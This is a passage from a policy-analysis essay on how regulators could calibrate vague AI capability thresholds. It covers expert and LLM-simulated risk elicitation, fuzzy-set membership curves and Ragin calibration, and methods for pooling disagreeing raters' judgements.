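The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts assessed only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against a smaller company. Each made about 50 estimates, because the model of the attack has ten components and the researchers chose five levels of capability for each. For every estimate, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range.

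The experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, and the spread in quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. According to the paper, this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline for attacks without AI and gave a figure one third as large. Another gave the same answer at every capability level.

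Experts tended to state wider ranges when they were further from the group average, but the strength of this relationship varied. The correlation was 0.38 on average, and between experts it varied from 0.08 to 0.8. So a regulator can't assume that an expert who states a narrow range knows more. The group average may also be wrong.

For the other eight attacks, the estimates came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulating five cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware attack, where comparison with people was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human ones by 6 per cent on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. These errors multiply, so if all three quantities in the formula were 70 per cent too low, the estimated damage would be about 1/37 of the correct figure. In the study, the human experts' estimate of the increase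 in damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

The simulated experts sometimes estimated a smaller increase in risk for a more capable model, although they had been told that it could do everything the weaker model could. They also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. The authors advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated both SaferAI studies with panels of five simulated experts. Fritz also co-authored the larger SaferAI study, so this is not a fully independent check. In the pilot, the two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A panel run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by 5.0 points, and one run on Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. Because the two human groups were so far apart, a simulated panel's agreement with one of them is weak evidence of accuracy.

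In the repeat of the larger study, the simulated panels again came close to the human medians for probabilities but diverged from them on counts. Their estimates of ransom payments were also too low at first. The briefing listed a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the size of the payment itself. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6 per cent of the human median.

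Most of the variety among simulated experts comes from the choice of language model, so five simulated experts are not equivalent to five people. Before any discussion, different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, and the same character played by different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the difference between characters fell to 0.5, while the difference between models hardly changed.

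Lorenz and Fritz also tested predictions of how well AI agents had scored on three cybersecurity benchmarks, which they could check against the real scores. The two leading models' predictions were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks and left only the numbers, the predictions correlated negatively with the real scores on two of the three benchmarks. A regulator that hid model names from simulated raters would need to test whether samples of the models' work made up for the missing names.

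Simulated raters have a more basic limitation when the question is what a word means. If a degree is the share of sharp lines that experts accept, a language model can only predict what the experts would say, whereas it might in principle estimate the chance of an attack better than experts do.

### Two different questions

SaferAI's experts and the raters in the earlier protocol both link a capability to a number between 0 and 1, so it is easy to confuse the two exercises:

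| | How well does the word fit? | How likely is harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | From what gain is a model clearly substantially more capable? | If this is the hardest task a model can solve, how likely is an attack to succeed? |
| Input | A gain over a reference model | A level of capability in a described situation |
| Meaning of 0.7 | 70 per cent of acceptable sharp lines are at or below this gain | The event has a 70 per cent chance |
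| What the rater must assume | The index and the purpose of the clause | The attackers, their access to the model, the defences and the time available |
| Why raters disagree | They use the word differently | They have different information, make different assumptions or make mistakes |
| Effect of more evidence | None on the degree, once the gain is exactly known | It can narrow the range |

The two answers can conflict. In an invented example, model A gains 9 points over its reference model, mostly in mathematics. On the wider curve used earlier, this gain is substantial to a degree of 0.7, but experts think the model raises an attacker's chance of success only from 25 to 27 per cent. Model B gains 3 points, a degree of 0.1, but it can now do the one step that used to stop most attackers, and the chance rises to 50 per cent. A rule about substantial gains would therefore apply to A, even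 though B is the model that a rule about harm would cover.

Asking about harm instead of capability doesn't remove vagueness, because someone still has to decide how much risk is too much. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise developers and governments to identify "minimal" and "substantial" increases in risk by comparison with a base case, but "substantial" is as vague for risk as it is for capability.

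### Which question should a duty depend on?

The argument for using harm is that the rule usually exists to prevent it. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, and the example of models A and B illustrates why. A risk estimate can also take safeguards into account. If a company makes its model much harder to misuse, the chance of harm falls but the gain on the index stays the same, so a rule based on the gain doesn't account for the safeguards. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey agreed that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (1.22).

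The first argument for using the word is that if a statute says "substantially more capable", an agency has to decide whether those words apply, and an estimate of ransomware losses doesn't settle that. Such estimates are also weakly grounded. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or new catastrophes may give a very broad plausible range instead of a line. Participants in the survey agreed that risk estimation methods are unreliable (1.23) and that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). Outsiders can more easily check a gain on a published index.

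On present evidence, a legal duty shouldn't start at a particular estimated probability of harm. In the pilot, whether the duty applied would have depended on which discussion group made the estimate. But estimates of harm can help a legislature choose which capabilities to regulate and how heavy the duties should be, because these choices don't require an exact figure. They can also reveal cases like model B, which the word doesn't cover and which need a separate rule.

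### How well experts judge capability

The evidence that experts can rank capability levels is encouraging but weak. In the larger SaferAI study, the human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with task difficulty. However, the experts saw all the task descriptions together, which may have led them to give rising estimates. Some participants in the pilot reported an urge to raise the probability with each new puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

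Experts seem to do more than follow the ranking by human solving time. Two of the three Group A members who rated both puzzles gave a lower probability for the two-hour puzzle than for the 42-minute one. One explained that the longer puzzle was more tedious and needed less creativity. These experts were judging what a solution would indicate about the model's usefulness.

The experts agreed closely about harm only for the easiest puzzles. After discussion, all seven answers for the easiest one were between 25.5 and 30 per cent, but everyone had started from the same 25 per cent baseline, so the agreement may reflect that baseline more than shared knowledge. For the hardest puzzle, the answers ranged from 38 to 75 per cent. Neither study can show which experts were right, because nobody has observed how often such attacks succeed at each level of capability.

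The second round of answers doesn't measure consistency either, because the experts had heard each other's arguments between rounds. Discussion can evidently lead to large corrections, as one expert lowered their estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75 to 30 per cent.

Raters who judge the word "substantial" have an easier task in one respect, since they don't have to imagine attackers and defences, so some of the disagreement found in SaferAI's studies should not arise. The size of this effect is hard to predict, because the hen experts described earlier disagreed widely about a single word even on a scale as simple as birds per square metre.

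## How the shape of the curve moves the trigger

A panel can judge only a few gains, but the next model could have any gain, so the regulator needs a curve to supply the degrees between the judged points. Several curves can fit the same judgements, and they don't all put the triggers at the same gains.

The main example keeps the invented anchors of 2 points for "clearly not" and 12 points for "clearly yes", and adds a third at 7 points, the crossover point, on which experts also agree.

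### Four kinds of curve

The straight ramp is the curve used so far:

μ(g) = (g − 2) / 10 for gains between 2 and 12

On the ramp, every extra point of gain adds the same amount to the degree. If degrees are shares of acceptable sharp lines, using the ramp means assuming that those lines are spread evenly over the borderline zone. The two outer anchors are enough to define the ramp. The third, the crossover point, is a useful check, because if experts had put it at 5, one straight line couldn't pass through all three.

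Zadeh's S-curve joins two pieces of a parabola:

- μ(g) = 2 × ((g − 2) / 10)² for gains from 2 to 7
- μ(g) = 1 − 2 × ((12 − g) / 10)² for gains from 7 to 12

This curve rises slowly near the outer anchors and fastest at the crossover point, so using it means assuming that acceptable lines cluster in the middle of the zone. It needs only two anchors.

The logistic curve has the same form as the formula behind Epoch's index:

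μ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6(g − 7)))

On a logistic curve, the log-odds of the degree rise in a straight line, here by 0.6 per point. The odds are the degree divided by 1 minus the degree, so a degree of 0.8 has odds of 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The curve never reaches 0 or 1, so the outer anchors need values close to them. A common convention gives them log-odds of −3 and 3, which correspond to degrees of 0.047 and 0.953. A logistic curve needs two numbers, a crossover point and a slope, and using one means assuming that the borderline zone fades out without a definite end.

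A free monotone fit assumes only that the degree never falls as the gain rises. The regulator starts with the observed share at each tested gain. If a larger gain has a lower share than a smaller one, the regulator replaces both shares with their average. For example, shares of 0.40 at 6 points and 0.35 at 8 points both become 0.375 if the same number of raters judged each gain. The fit can't impose a wrong shape, but it doesn't determine the degrees between tested gains. With the three anchors alone, the curve could reach 0.8 anywhere between 7 and 12 points, so the regulator would need many judgements close to each cut level.

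*Calibration*, a chapter of a guide to software for fuzzy-set research, gives a formula that covers both the ramp and the S-curve. With the anchors used here, the part above the crossover point is:

μ(g) = 1 − ½ × ((12 − g) / 5)^a

Setting the exponent a to 1 gives the ramp, and setting it to 2 gives the S-curve. With an exponent of 3.5, the curve does not match the logistic well when the two share anchors, although the chapter calls them remarkably similar. A gain of 9 points has a degree of 0.92 on that curve and 0.77 on the logistic.

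### Where each curve puts the trigger

To find a trigger, the regulator sets the formula equal to the cut level and solves for the gain. For a cut level of 0.8, the calculations are:

- **Ramp:** (g − 2) / 10 = 0.8, so g = 10.0.
- **Logistic:** the log-odds of 0.8 are 1.386, and 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.3, so g = 7 + 2.3 = 9.3.
- **S-curve:** 2 × ((12 − g) / 10)² = 0.2, so 12 − g = 3.2 and g = 8.8.

Other cut levels give these triggers, in points of gain:

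| Cut level | Ramp | Logistic | S-curve | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 11.3 | 3.4 |

If the frontier advances 14 points a year, it crosses the gap in about a month at a cut level of 0.8 and in five and a half weeks at 0.95. At 0.99 it takes almost three months, because the logistic curve reaches that degree only well above the 12 points at which the experts had already said "clearly yes". A regulator that uses a logistic curve should therefore avoid cut levels above 0.95.

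The choice of curve can determine whether a duty applies to a model. A gain of 9 points has a degree of 0.7 on the ramp, 0.77 on the logistic and 0.82 on the S-curve. If the cut level for an outside audit is 0.75, as in the opening example, a model with this gain must pass the audit under the logistic and the S-curve, but not under the ramp.

When curves share anchors, their shape matters little near the crossover point and more at high or low cut levels, where a panel also provides the least evidence. If each member of a 30-person panel draws one sharp line, about 15 lines lie on each side of the trigger for 0.5. Only one or two lie above the trigger for 0.95, so that trigger depends either on the strictest one or two raters or on the curve's formula.

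### Fitting a curve to the answers

Real answers won't lie exactly on any of these curves. If the panel's answers give a degree for each tested gain, the regulator can choose the best curve by least squares. For each curve, it subtracts the curve's degree from the panel's at every tested gain, squares the differences and adds them up. It then chooses the curve with the smallest total.

In an invented example, the panel's average degrees are 0.05, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.95 for gains of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 points. The ramp gives 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so it misses by 0.05 four times and its squared errors sum to 0.010. The sum is 0.012 for the S-curve and 0.003 for the logistic. The logistic fits best, although all three are close. In a full fit, a computer also adjusts the crossover point and slope to minimize this sum.

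Squaring the errors gives large ones a lot of weight, so one eccentric rater, like the hen expert who put the borderline zone between 20 and 25 birds, can shift the whole curve. *On Elicitation of Membership Functions* (2002) proposes first marking out roughly where the term applies at all, then estimating the details of a chosen type of curve from data. It also raises the option of using robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme answers.

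Yes-or-no answers call for a different method, called maximum likelihood. The regulator treats the curve's degree at a given gain as the chance that a randomly chosen rater says yes. It then multiplies these chances over all the answers:

likelihood = the product of μ(g) for every "yes" and 1 − μ(g) for every "no"

The best curve is the one that makes the actual answers most probable. In another invented example, ten raters judge gains of 5, 7 and 9 points, and 2, 5 and 8 of them, respectively, say yes. These answers are 1.6 times as probable on the S-curve as on the ramp, but only 1.03 times as probable on the S-curve as on the logistic. This is far too little evidence to choose a shape. If the proportions stayed the same, a panel would need about 60 raters for the answers to be 20 times as probable on the S-curve as on the ramp, and nearly a thousand to reach that ratio against the logistic.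 These figures are optimistic because they treat one rater's three answers as independent. Asking about gains nearer the outer anchors would distinguish the S-curve from the logistic with fewer raters.

With maximum likelihood, one careless answer can also distort the fit of a curve with definite ends. If a rater says no to a gain of 14 points, a ramp that ends at 12 assigns that answer a probability of zero, which makes the likelihood of the full set of answers zero. The fit then has to stretch the ramp beyond 14. The logistic assigns the same answer a probability of about 1.5 per cent, so its fit hardly changes.

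### Ragin's calibration

The convention of log-odds of −3 and 3 comes from the sociologist Charles Ragin. He developed Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA), a method that compares cases such as countries to find which combinations of conditions go with an outcome. In its fuzzy-set version, researchers must first turn ordinary measurements into degrees, a step they call calibration. Ragin, in *Fuzzy Sets*, illustrates his "direct method" with income per head and the term "developed country":

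1. The researcher chooses three anchors. A country with $2,500 per head is clearly not developed, one with $5,000 is at the crossover point, and one with $20,000 is clearly developed.
2. The researcher subtracts the crossover value from each country's income. Turkey, with $2,980, comes to −$2,020.
3. The researcher converts that difference to log-odds. Below the crossover point, $2,500 is worth 3 units, so each dollar counts for 0.0012. Above it, $15,000 is worth 3 units, so each dollar counts for 0.0002. Turkey's log-odds are therefore −2.42.
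4. The researcher converts log-odds into a degree by the formula e^L / (1 + e^L), where L is the log-odds. Turkey's degree is 0.08.

Each side of the crossover point has its own slope, so the method still works when that point isn't halfway between the outer anchors. A different term needs different anchors. For "at least moderately developed", Ragin uses $1,000, $2,500 and $7,500, which raises Turkey's degree of membership to 0.57.

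Ragin insists that anchors must come from knowledge outside the data, much as the Celsius scale depends on the freezing and boiling points of water. Above-average income doesn't by itself make a country developed. He admits that social scientists lack agreed standards for most terms, and his income figures only illustrate the technique. Regulators lack such standards too, and the expert panel is meant to supply them.

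Some software can instead derive the shape of the curve from the distribution of the data. That would be a poor choice for capability, because the curve would measure how unusual a gain is rather than whether it is substantial. Among the 12 record-setting models since o1-mini, the largest gain over the previous record was 6.03 points. If a regulator built a curve from those gains alone, 6.03 would have a degree of 1, although the experts in the example place it below the crossover point.

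Small differences between versions of the method can also move a trigger. *Calibration* notes that log-odds of 3 correspond to a degree of 0.9526, while a degree of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.944. Some software uses 3 and some uses 2.944. In the capability example, the trigger for a cut level of 0.95 is 11.9 points with 3 and 12.0 points with 2.944. A rule should therefore state the formula, because "a logistic curve" doesn't determine the exact trigger.

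Ragin also offers an indirect method, which suits a regulator that has verdicts on real models. The researcher sorts cases into six groups, from completely out of the set to completely in it, and gives the groups provisional membership degrees of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A regression then refines these degrees using the measured values. Raters could sort pairs of models this way without seeing an index score.

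### Moving the anchors

Critics of QCA worry that its results depend too much on the anchors. In *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground*, Krogslund, Choi and Poertner reran published studies with slightly different crossover points. In a study of welfare spending in South Korea, the number of different explanations the method could produce more than doubled when they randomly shifted the points by up to 2.5 per cent. In a study of trade reform in Latin America, shifts of up to 5 per cent made little difference as long as another of the method's settings stayed above 0.5. Skaaning had earlier found QCA results fairly stable, but Krogslund and colleagues reply that he tried only a few widely spaced values.

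The Korean result is a serious warning for QCA, but the count overstates the problem because it covers the full range of the method's other settings, including low ones that its users generally avoid. A regulatory trigger is less fragile because it moves smoothly with its anchors, whereas QCA puts degrees of membership through a logical reduction that can jump from one explanation to another. In the capability example, 2.5 per cent of the crossover value is less than 0.2 points, or under five days of progress at the frontier. Only models within that margin would be classified differently.

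Larger disagreements about anchors matter more, and their effect depends on the cut level. The following table starts from the logistic curve in the example and shows how far each change moves the trigger, in points:

| Change | At 0.5 | At 0.8 | At 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover point from 7 to 8 | +1.0 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Upper anchor from 12 to 13 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Ramp instead of logistic | 0.0 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
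| S-curve instead of logistic | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

At a cut level of 0.5, the regulator should focus on the crossover point and can ignore the curve's shape. But at 0.95, choosing the S-curve over the logistic moves the trigger more than a full point of disagreement about where "clearly yes" begins.

The evidence in several sources that shape hardly matters doesn't carry over to high cut levels. *Calibration* finds no evidence that the type of curve dramatically alters QCA results when the anchors stay the same, but QCA sorts its cases at a degree of 0.5, where curves with the same anchors agree by construction. *A hypothesis testing based discussion* reports that exact shape also seems not to matter in several studies of fuzzy logical models, though the answer depends on the context. *Case Study Based Sensitivity Analysis of Scale Estimates* concludes that the shape chosen for fuzzy data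 scarcely influences statistical conclusions. Small differences can average out in statistics that summarise many observations, but not in a trigger, which comes from a single point on a single curve.

Rutten (2025), in *Making degreeness count in QCA*, points out that researchers give a meaning to only three values, the anchors, and then treat equal steps in degree between them as equal in meaning. A rise in monthly income from £1,000 to £2,000 can mean a household no longer needs food banks, while a rise from £7,000 to £8,000 may only buy a better car. He adds that a precisely calibrated fuzzy set is no longer vague, which makes the name an oxymoron.

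Defining a degree as a share of acceptable lines partly answers the first objection, because a step of 0.1 then always represents a tenth of the lines. This holds only if the raters actually supplied those lines. If the regulator has only three anchors and a formula, the shares between the anchors are guesses, and Rutten's objection applies in full.

He proposes replacing degrees with qualifying words such as "somewhat", "moderately", "considerably" and "very", each with its own threshold. A regulator could attach the notice to "somewhat more capable" and the audit to "considerably more capable", then ask experts where each word begins. Every trigger would then rest on a direct judgement instead of a formula. But each of these words also has borderline cases, so the regulator would have to settle several vague terms instead of one.

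### Is a straight line the natural default?

Most applications of fuzzy sets use straight lines for the curve, usually because they are easy to handle. Kreinovich, Quijas and colleagues explain this choice in *Simple Linear Interpolation Explains All Usual Choices in Fuzzy Techniques*. An expert can answer only so many questions, so someone has to fill in the values between the answers. The simplest function that equals 0 at one anchor and 1 at the other is a straight line.

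Simplicity alone is a weak reason to impose a duty at one gain and not another. Kreinovich, Kosheleva and Shahbazova offer a stronger argument in *Type-2 Fuzzy Analysis Explains Ubiquity of Triangular and Trapezoid Membership Functions*. They start from the rule that nearby values should have similar degrees of membership, and look for the curve that follows it best.

If the regulator divides the zone from 2 to 12 points into five steps of 2 points, the degree has to rise by a total of 1 over those steps. The ramp rises by 0.2 at every step, while the S-curve rises by 0.08, 0.24, 0.36, 0.24 and 0.08. If the regulator judges curves by their largest jump, the ramp is best, because any curve with unequal jumps must have one larger than 0.2. The ramp is also better if the regulator adds up the squares of the jumps and prefers the lower total, which is 0.20 for the ramp and 0.26 for the S-curve.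 Kreinovich and colleagues show that the ramp is also best under a third rule, which multiplies the degrees to which each jump counts as small.

The proof is sound, but it assumes we know only the two ends of the zone. If the panel's lines cluster around 7 points, the curve should rise faster there to reflect the experts' answers. The closeness rule also ignores slope. The ramp's slope jumps from zero to 0.1 per point at the lower anchor, so a rule that also kept neighbouring slopes close would favour a curve that rises gradually from the anchor.

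For one rater who names two anchors and has no further view, the ramp is still a reasonable default because it is easy to check and gives equal weight to every part of the zone. But a panel's average curve need not be straight, even if every rater's curve is. Suppose three raters have borderline zones from 2 to 8, from 4.5 to 9.5 and from 6 to 12 points. At a gain of 9 points, their ramps give degrees of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.8. The trigger for 0.8 is then 9.0 points, one point below the 10.0 that a single ramp from 2 to 12 would give. The average curve is flatter at the ends and steeper in the middle because few of the raters' zones reach the extremes.

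Averaging also makes the choice of shape less important. If the regulator uses an S-curve instead of a ramp for each of these three raters, the trigger for 0.8 moves only from 9.0 to 8.8. A regulator that has every rater's two anchors should therefore average the individual ramps rather than draw one ramp between the panel's outermost anchors.

### Letting experts and data shape the curve together

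Researchers have recently tried to avoid choosing a shape in advance. García-Zamora, Figueira and Couceiro (2026), in *A hybrid approach for building fuzzy numbers*, object that using ready-made triangles and trapezoids assumes everyone understands a word in the same way. Curves built only from data, however, depend entirely on the quality and quantity of that data. In the paper's method, a computer proposes a curve and an expert can correct it.

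The computer first groups the data around a few central values using fuzzy k-means. Each observation belongs partly to several groups, and more strongly to those with nearer centres. In ordinary fuzzy k-means, an observation can belong partly to every group, so the curves can fall and then rise again. García-Zamora and colleagues allow it to belong only to the groups whose centres lie on either side of it, so each curve rises once and falls once. The computer then converts the results into blank cards like those in the deck-of-cards method, and the expert adds or removes cards until the spacing looks right.

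The expert's part is essential because the computer's proposal depends on a setting called the fuzzifier, which controls how much neighbouring groups overlap. Suppose the computer finds one group centred on a gain of 2 points and another on 12. Membership in the upper group reaches 0.8 at 8.7 points with a fuzzifier of 2, and at 7.9 points with 1.5, the other typical value. The choice of fuzzifier therefore moves the trigger by three weeks of progress at the frontier, though no expert would have a view on which value is right.

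García-Zamora and colleagues demonstrate the method on educational performance data, which leaves its value for legal terms untested. For a capability rule, the choice of data would matter most. Using the computer to group the gains of released models would repeat the mistake of treating unusual gains as substantial ones. It would be more sensible to group the sharp lines that raters had drawn, and the raters could then examine the resulting curve and challenge it.

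Correcting the curve after it is first drawn gives someone a chance to influence where the trigger falls, which is another reason to leave the cut levels undecided until the panel has finished. The regulator should also choose the formula and any technical settings before it collects answers, and publish the triggers that the other common curve shapes would have produced.

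## Disagreement among raters

A pooled curve gives each gain a single degree, however much the raters disagree. A 9-point gain gets an average degree of 0.7 if two raters both give it 0.7, but also if one gives it 1 and the other 0.4. In the second case, the regulator should find out why the raters differ before it attaches a duty to the result.

### Four sources of disagreement

Raters may understand the term differently. Even organisations that publish definitions don't always agree on them. The US National Intelligence Council defines "very likely" as 80 to 95 per cent, while Britain's Defence Intelligence defines it as 75 to 85 per cent. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) point out in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that the two agencies' definitions differ for every phrase. On an AI panel, one rater may call a gain substantial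 if it exceeds the usual step between releases, and another only if it makes earlier safety tests worthless.

Raters who agree on what a term means may still disagree about the models. A rater who has watched the newer model fail at long tasks may think its benchmark scores exaggerate the improvement. Showing all raters the same evidence can reduce this disagreement.

Some raters answer carelessly or inconsistently. In a survey described in *From Interval-Valued Data to General Type-2 Fuzzy Sets* (Wagner, Miller and colleagues, 2014), students rated a restaurant's food by marking a range between 0 and 1. One participant marked 0.62 to 0.70, then 0.31 to 0.91 about eight weeks later. The participant may have been careless or may have forgotten the meal.

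Finally, raters may want different things from the rule. Someone who favours more audits can set low anchors, with or without noticing, and someone who thinks audits waste money can set high ones.

When a phrase contains several vague words, it is harder to tell which of them raters disagree about. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) discusses the statement that a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation is "very unlikely". Readers may disagree about what "very unlikely" means, or about which changes are large and abrupt. Likewise, raters who disagree about "substantially more capable" may differ over "substantially" or over "more capable".

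Averaging deals with these sources in different ways:

| Source | What averaging does | How a regulator can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Different meanings | Hides the difference, and may produce a meaning that no rater holds | Ask for definitions and reasons, and look for clusters of answers |
| Different beliefs about the models | Reduces independent errors but keeps shared ones | Give everyone the same evidence and ask again |
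| Careless answers | Cancels random slips near the crossover point but flattens the curve | Repeat some cases |
| Different aims for the rule | Hides the difference, so the mix of raters decides the result | Tell different raters about different duties |

Adding raters who make similar careless slips doesn't correct the flattening those slips cause in the averaged curve. This is easy to overlook because averaging 30 numbers does shrink independent random errors to less than a fifth of their usual size. Suppose every rater would, on reflection, draw a sharp line at 8 points, but careless slips spread the lines they write down evenly from 6 to 10. The averaged curve correctly reaches 0.5 at 8 points, but it doesn't reach 0.8 until 9.2. To reduce the flattening, the regulator can ask each rater several times and average that rater's lines before pooling the curves.

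### An invented panel of eight

Eight invented raters each name two gains, one up to which the answer is clearly no and one from which it is clearly yes. A straight ramp joins each pair:

| Rater | Clearly not, up to | Clearly yes, from | Reaches 0.5 at | Reaches 0.8 at | Degree of a 9-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 6.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 7.8 | 1 |
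| 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 8.8 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 5 | 11 | 8 | 9.8 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 8 | 14 | 11 | 12.8 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 9 | 15 | 12 | 13.8 | 0 |

The eight degrees in the last column add up to 5.67, so the average degree of a 9-point gain is 0.71. At 6.75 points the degrees add up to 4, so the average is 0.5. The average is 0.79 at 10 points and reaches 0.8 at 10.1.

The median is the middle value, which for eight raters lies halfway between the fourth and fifth highest degrees. At 8.3 points, for example, those degrees are 0.88 and 0.72, so the median is 0.8. A regulator could also average the raters' anchors and draw one ramp between them, from 4.75 to 10 points. These methods give the following triggers:

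| Pooling method | Trigger for 0.5 | Trigger for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average degree, all eight raters | 6.75 | 10.1 |
| Median degree, all eight raters | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| One ramp between average anchors | 7.4 | 8.95 |
| Average degree, without raters 7 and 8 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| Median degree, without raters 7 and 8 | 6.0 | 7.4 |

The averaged and median triggers differ by only a quarter of a point at a cut level of 0.5, but by 1.8 points at 0.8, or about a month and a half of progress at the frontier. Leaving out raters 7 and 8 lowers the averaged trigger at 0.8 by 2.4 points and the median trigger by 0.9.

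The averaged trigger of 10.1 points is also later than six of the eight raters would set it. By that point, raters 1 to 5 have all said "clearly yes", while raters 7 and 8 give degrees of only 0.36 and 0.19. Pooling the two groups separately would start the duty at 7.7 points for the first six raters and 13.3 for the last two.

The raters on this panel may be using two definitions of "substantial". The first six raters' crossover points run from 4 to 8 points with no gap larger than one point, but rater 7's is three points above the highest of these. With so few raters, that gap could be a coincidence, and a larger panel would then fill it. The regulator should ask raters 6, 7 and 8 what they had in mind. If raters 7 and 8 were thinking of a new generation of models and the others of an unusually good update, averaging their answers would not give a sensible reading of the clause. In that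 case, the regulator should openly choose a definition, or ask the legislature to, and question the panel again.

A single extreme rater can shift the averaged trigger more at high cut levels. Suppose rater 8 changes the anchors from 9 and 15 to 20 and 26. The median doesn't move, and the averaged trigger for 0.8 moves only from 10.1 to 10.7, but the averaged trigger for 0.95 jumps from 13.3 to 23.6. The other seven raters can raise the average no higher than 0.875, so a duty with a higher cut level can't apply until rater 8 also gives a membership above zero.

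The median is attractive for that stability, but it can ignore a large minority of raters. It also fits badly with the definition of a degree as an average share of acceptable lines. Suppose one rater calls a gain small, another calls it moderate and a third calls it substantial. The median degree of each word is 0, as if none of them fitted, whereas the averages are a third each and add up to 1. The regulator should therefore use the average for the official curve and publish the median beside it. A large gap between the two is a reason to look at the individual answers.

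### Keeping or removing outliers

Researchers who build fuzzy sets from surveys disagree about what to do with answers like those of raters 7 and 8. In the Interval Approach, which Liu and Mendel introduced, people state the range of values that a word covers, and the analyst cleans the data before drawing any curve. As Wagner and colleagues describe it, the method works roughly like this:

1. Delete nonsensical answers, outliers, ranges outside a tolerance limit and ranges that don't overlap with any other.
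2. Treat each remaining range as a probability distribution, and calculate its mean and standard deviation.
3. Use the average endpoints to decide whether the word belongs at the left end, the right end or the middle of the scale. This determines the shape of the curves.
4. Convert each range into a curve of that shape with the same mean and standard deviation, and discard curves that fall outside the permitted scale.
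5. Lay the curves over one another and fit an upper and a lower edge around them.

When researchers applied this method to a large online survey, the area between the edges was much wider than in the original study. The Enhanced Interval Approach changes the cleaning rules to narrow this area. It also changes how the analyst calculates the lower edge for words in the middle of the scale.

Wagner and colleagues propose the Interval Agreement Approach, which keeps every answer unless the analyst knows it is bad. They argue that it is often impossible to tell whether an unusual answer is a mistake or a valid view that others have missed. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the curve. Havens, Wagner and Anderson, in *Efficient Modeling and Representation of Agreement in Interval-Valued Data*, give its formula in a simple form:

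degree at x = number of ranges that contain x / total number of ranges

In one of Wagner and colleagues' examples, four cybersecurity professionals judged how hard it would be to attack a component of a computer network, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very hard). Their ranges were 0.20 to 0.50, 0.40 to 0.80, 0.20 to 0.60 and 0.19 to 0.64. All four ranges include the values from 0.40 to 0.50, so the agreement level there is 1. At least three ranges include the values from 0.20 to 0.60, at least two include those from 0.20 to 0.64, and at least one includes those from 0.19 to 0.80. The expert who gave the highest range still counts, but the values that only this expert chose have an agreement level of 0.25.

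If raters answer more than once, the analyst first builds a curve for each rater and then combines the curves. This separates a rater's own inconsistency from disagreement between raters, which the older methods mix together.

Wagner and colleagues compared the three methods by centroid, the point at which the area under a curve would balance:

| Data | Interval Agreement Approach | Interval Approach | Enhanced Interval Approach |
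|---|---|---|---|
| Four cybersecurity experts, one round | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Three restaurant customers, two rounds | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Four invented experts, three rounds | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The methods give almost the same centroid for the invented experts, whose ranges overlap heavily. For the cybersecurity experts, the centroids from the two versions of the Interval Approach differ by 0.09, nearly a tenth of the scale. The comparison is rough because Wagner and colleagues had to adapt their data to run the older software. We also can't tell from it which method is right, since nobody knows the true centroid.

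In a survey about pubs in Nottingham, 18 residents marked the range that words such as "neutral" and "positive" covered on a scale up to 100. One resident placed "positive" between 34 and 69, well below the rest. Removing the outliers raised the centroid of "positive" from 76.3 to 81.7, but the centroid of "neutral" only moved from 52.1 to 51.4 because its two outliers lay on opposite sides and largely cancelled out.

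Wagner and colleagues conclude that outliers influence the curves without drastically altering them. That may be acceptable when describing a pub, but a legal trigger is more sensitive to outliers than a centroid is. In the eight-rater panel, a cleaning rule that deleted raters 7 and 8 would lower the averaged trigger for 0.8 from 10.1 to 7.7, in effect choosing between two possible definitions by statistical test. A regulator should therefore keep unusual answers unless the rater admits a mistake or a rule set in advance excludes them.

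Zhao, Wagner and colleagues, in *Interval Agreement Weighted Average*, add that the Interval Approach and its extensions assume the answers form a single peak. In their example, the answers are 1 to 3, 6 to 7 and 6 to 8, so the agreement curve has two separate humps, one for each view. They then summarise the humps as two ranges, 4.35 to 5.68 and 6.00 to 7.33. The first lies entirely in the gap between 3 and 6, where nobody had put an answer, so even a method designed to preserve disagreement can lose it in the summary.

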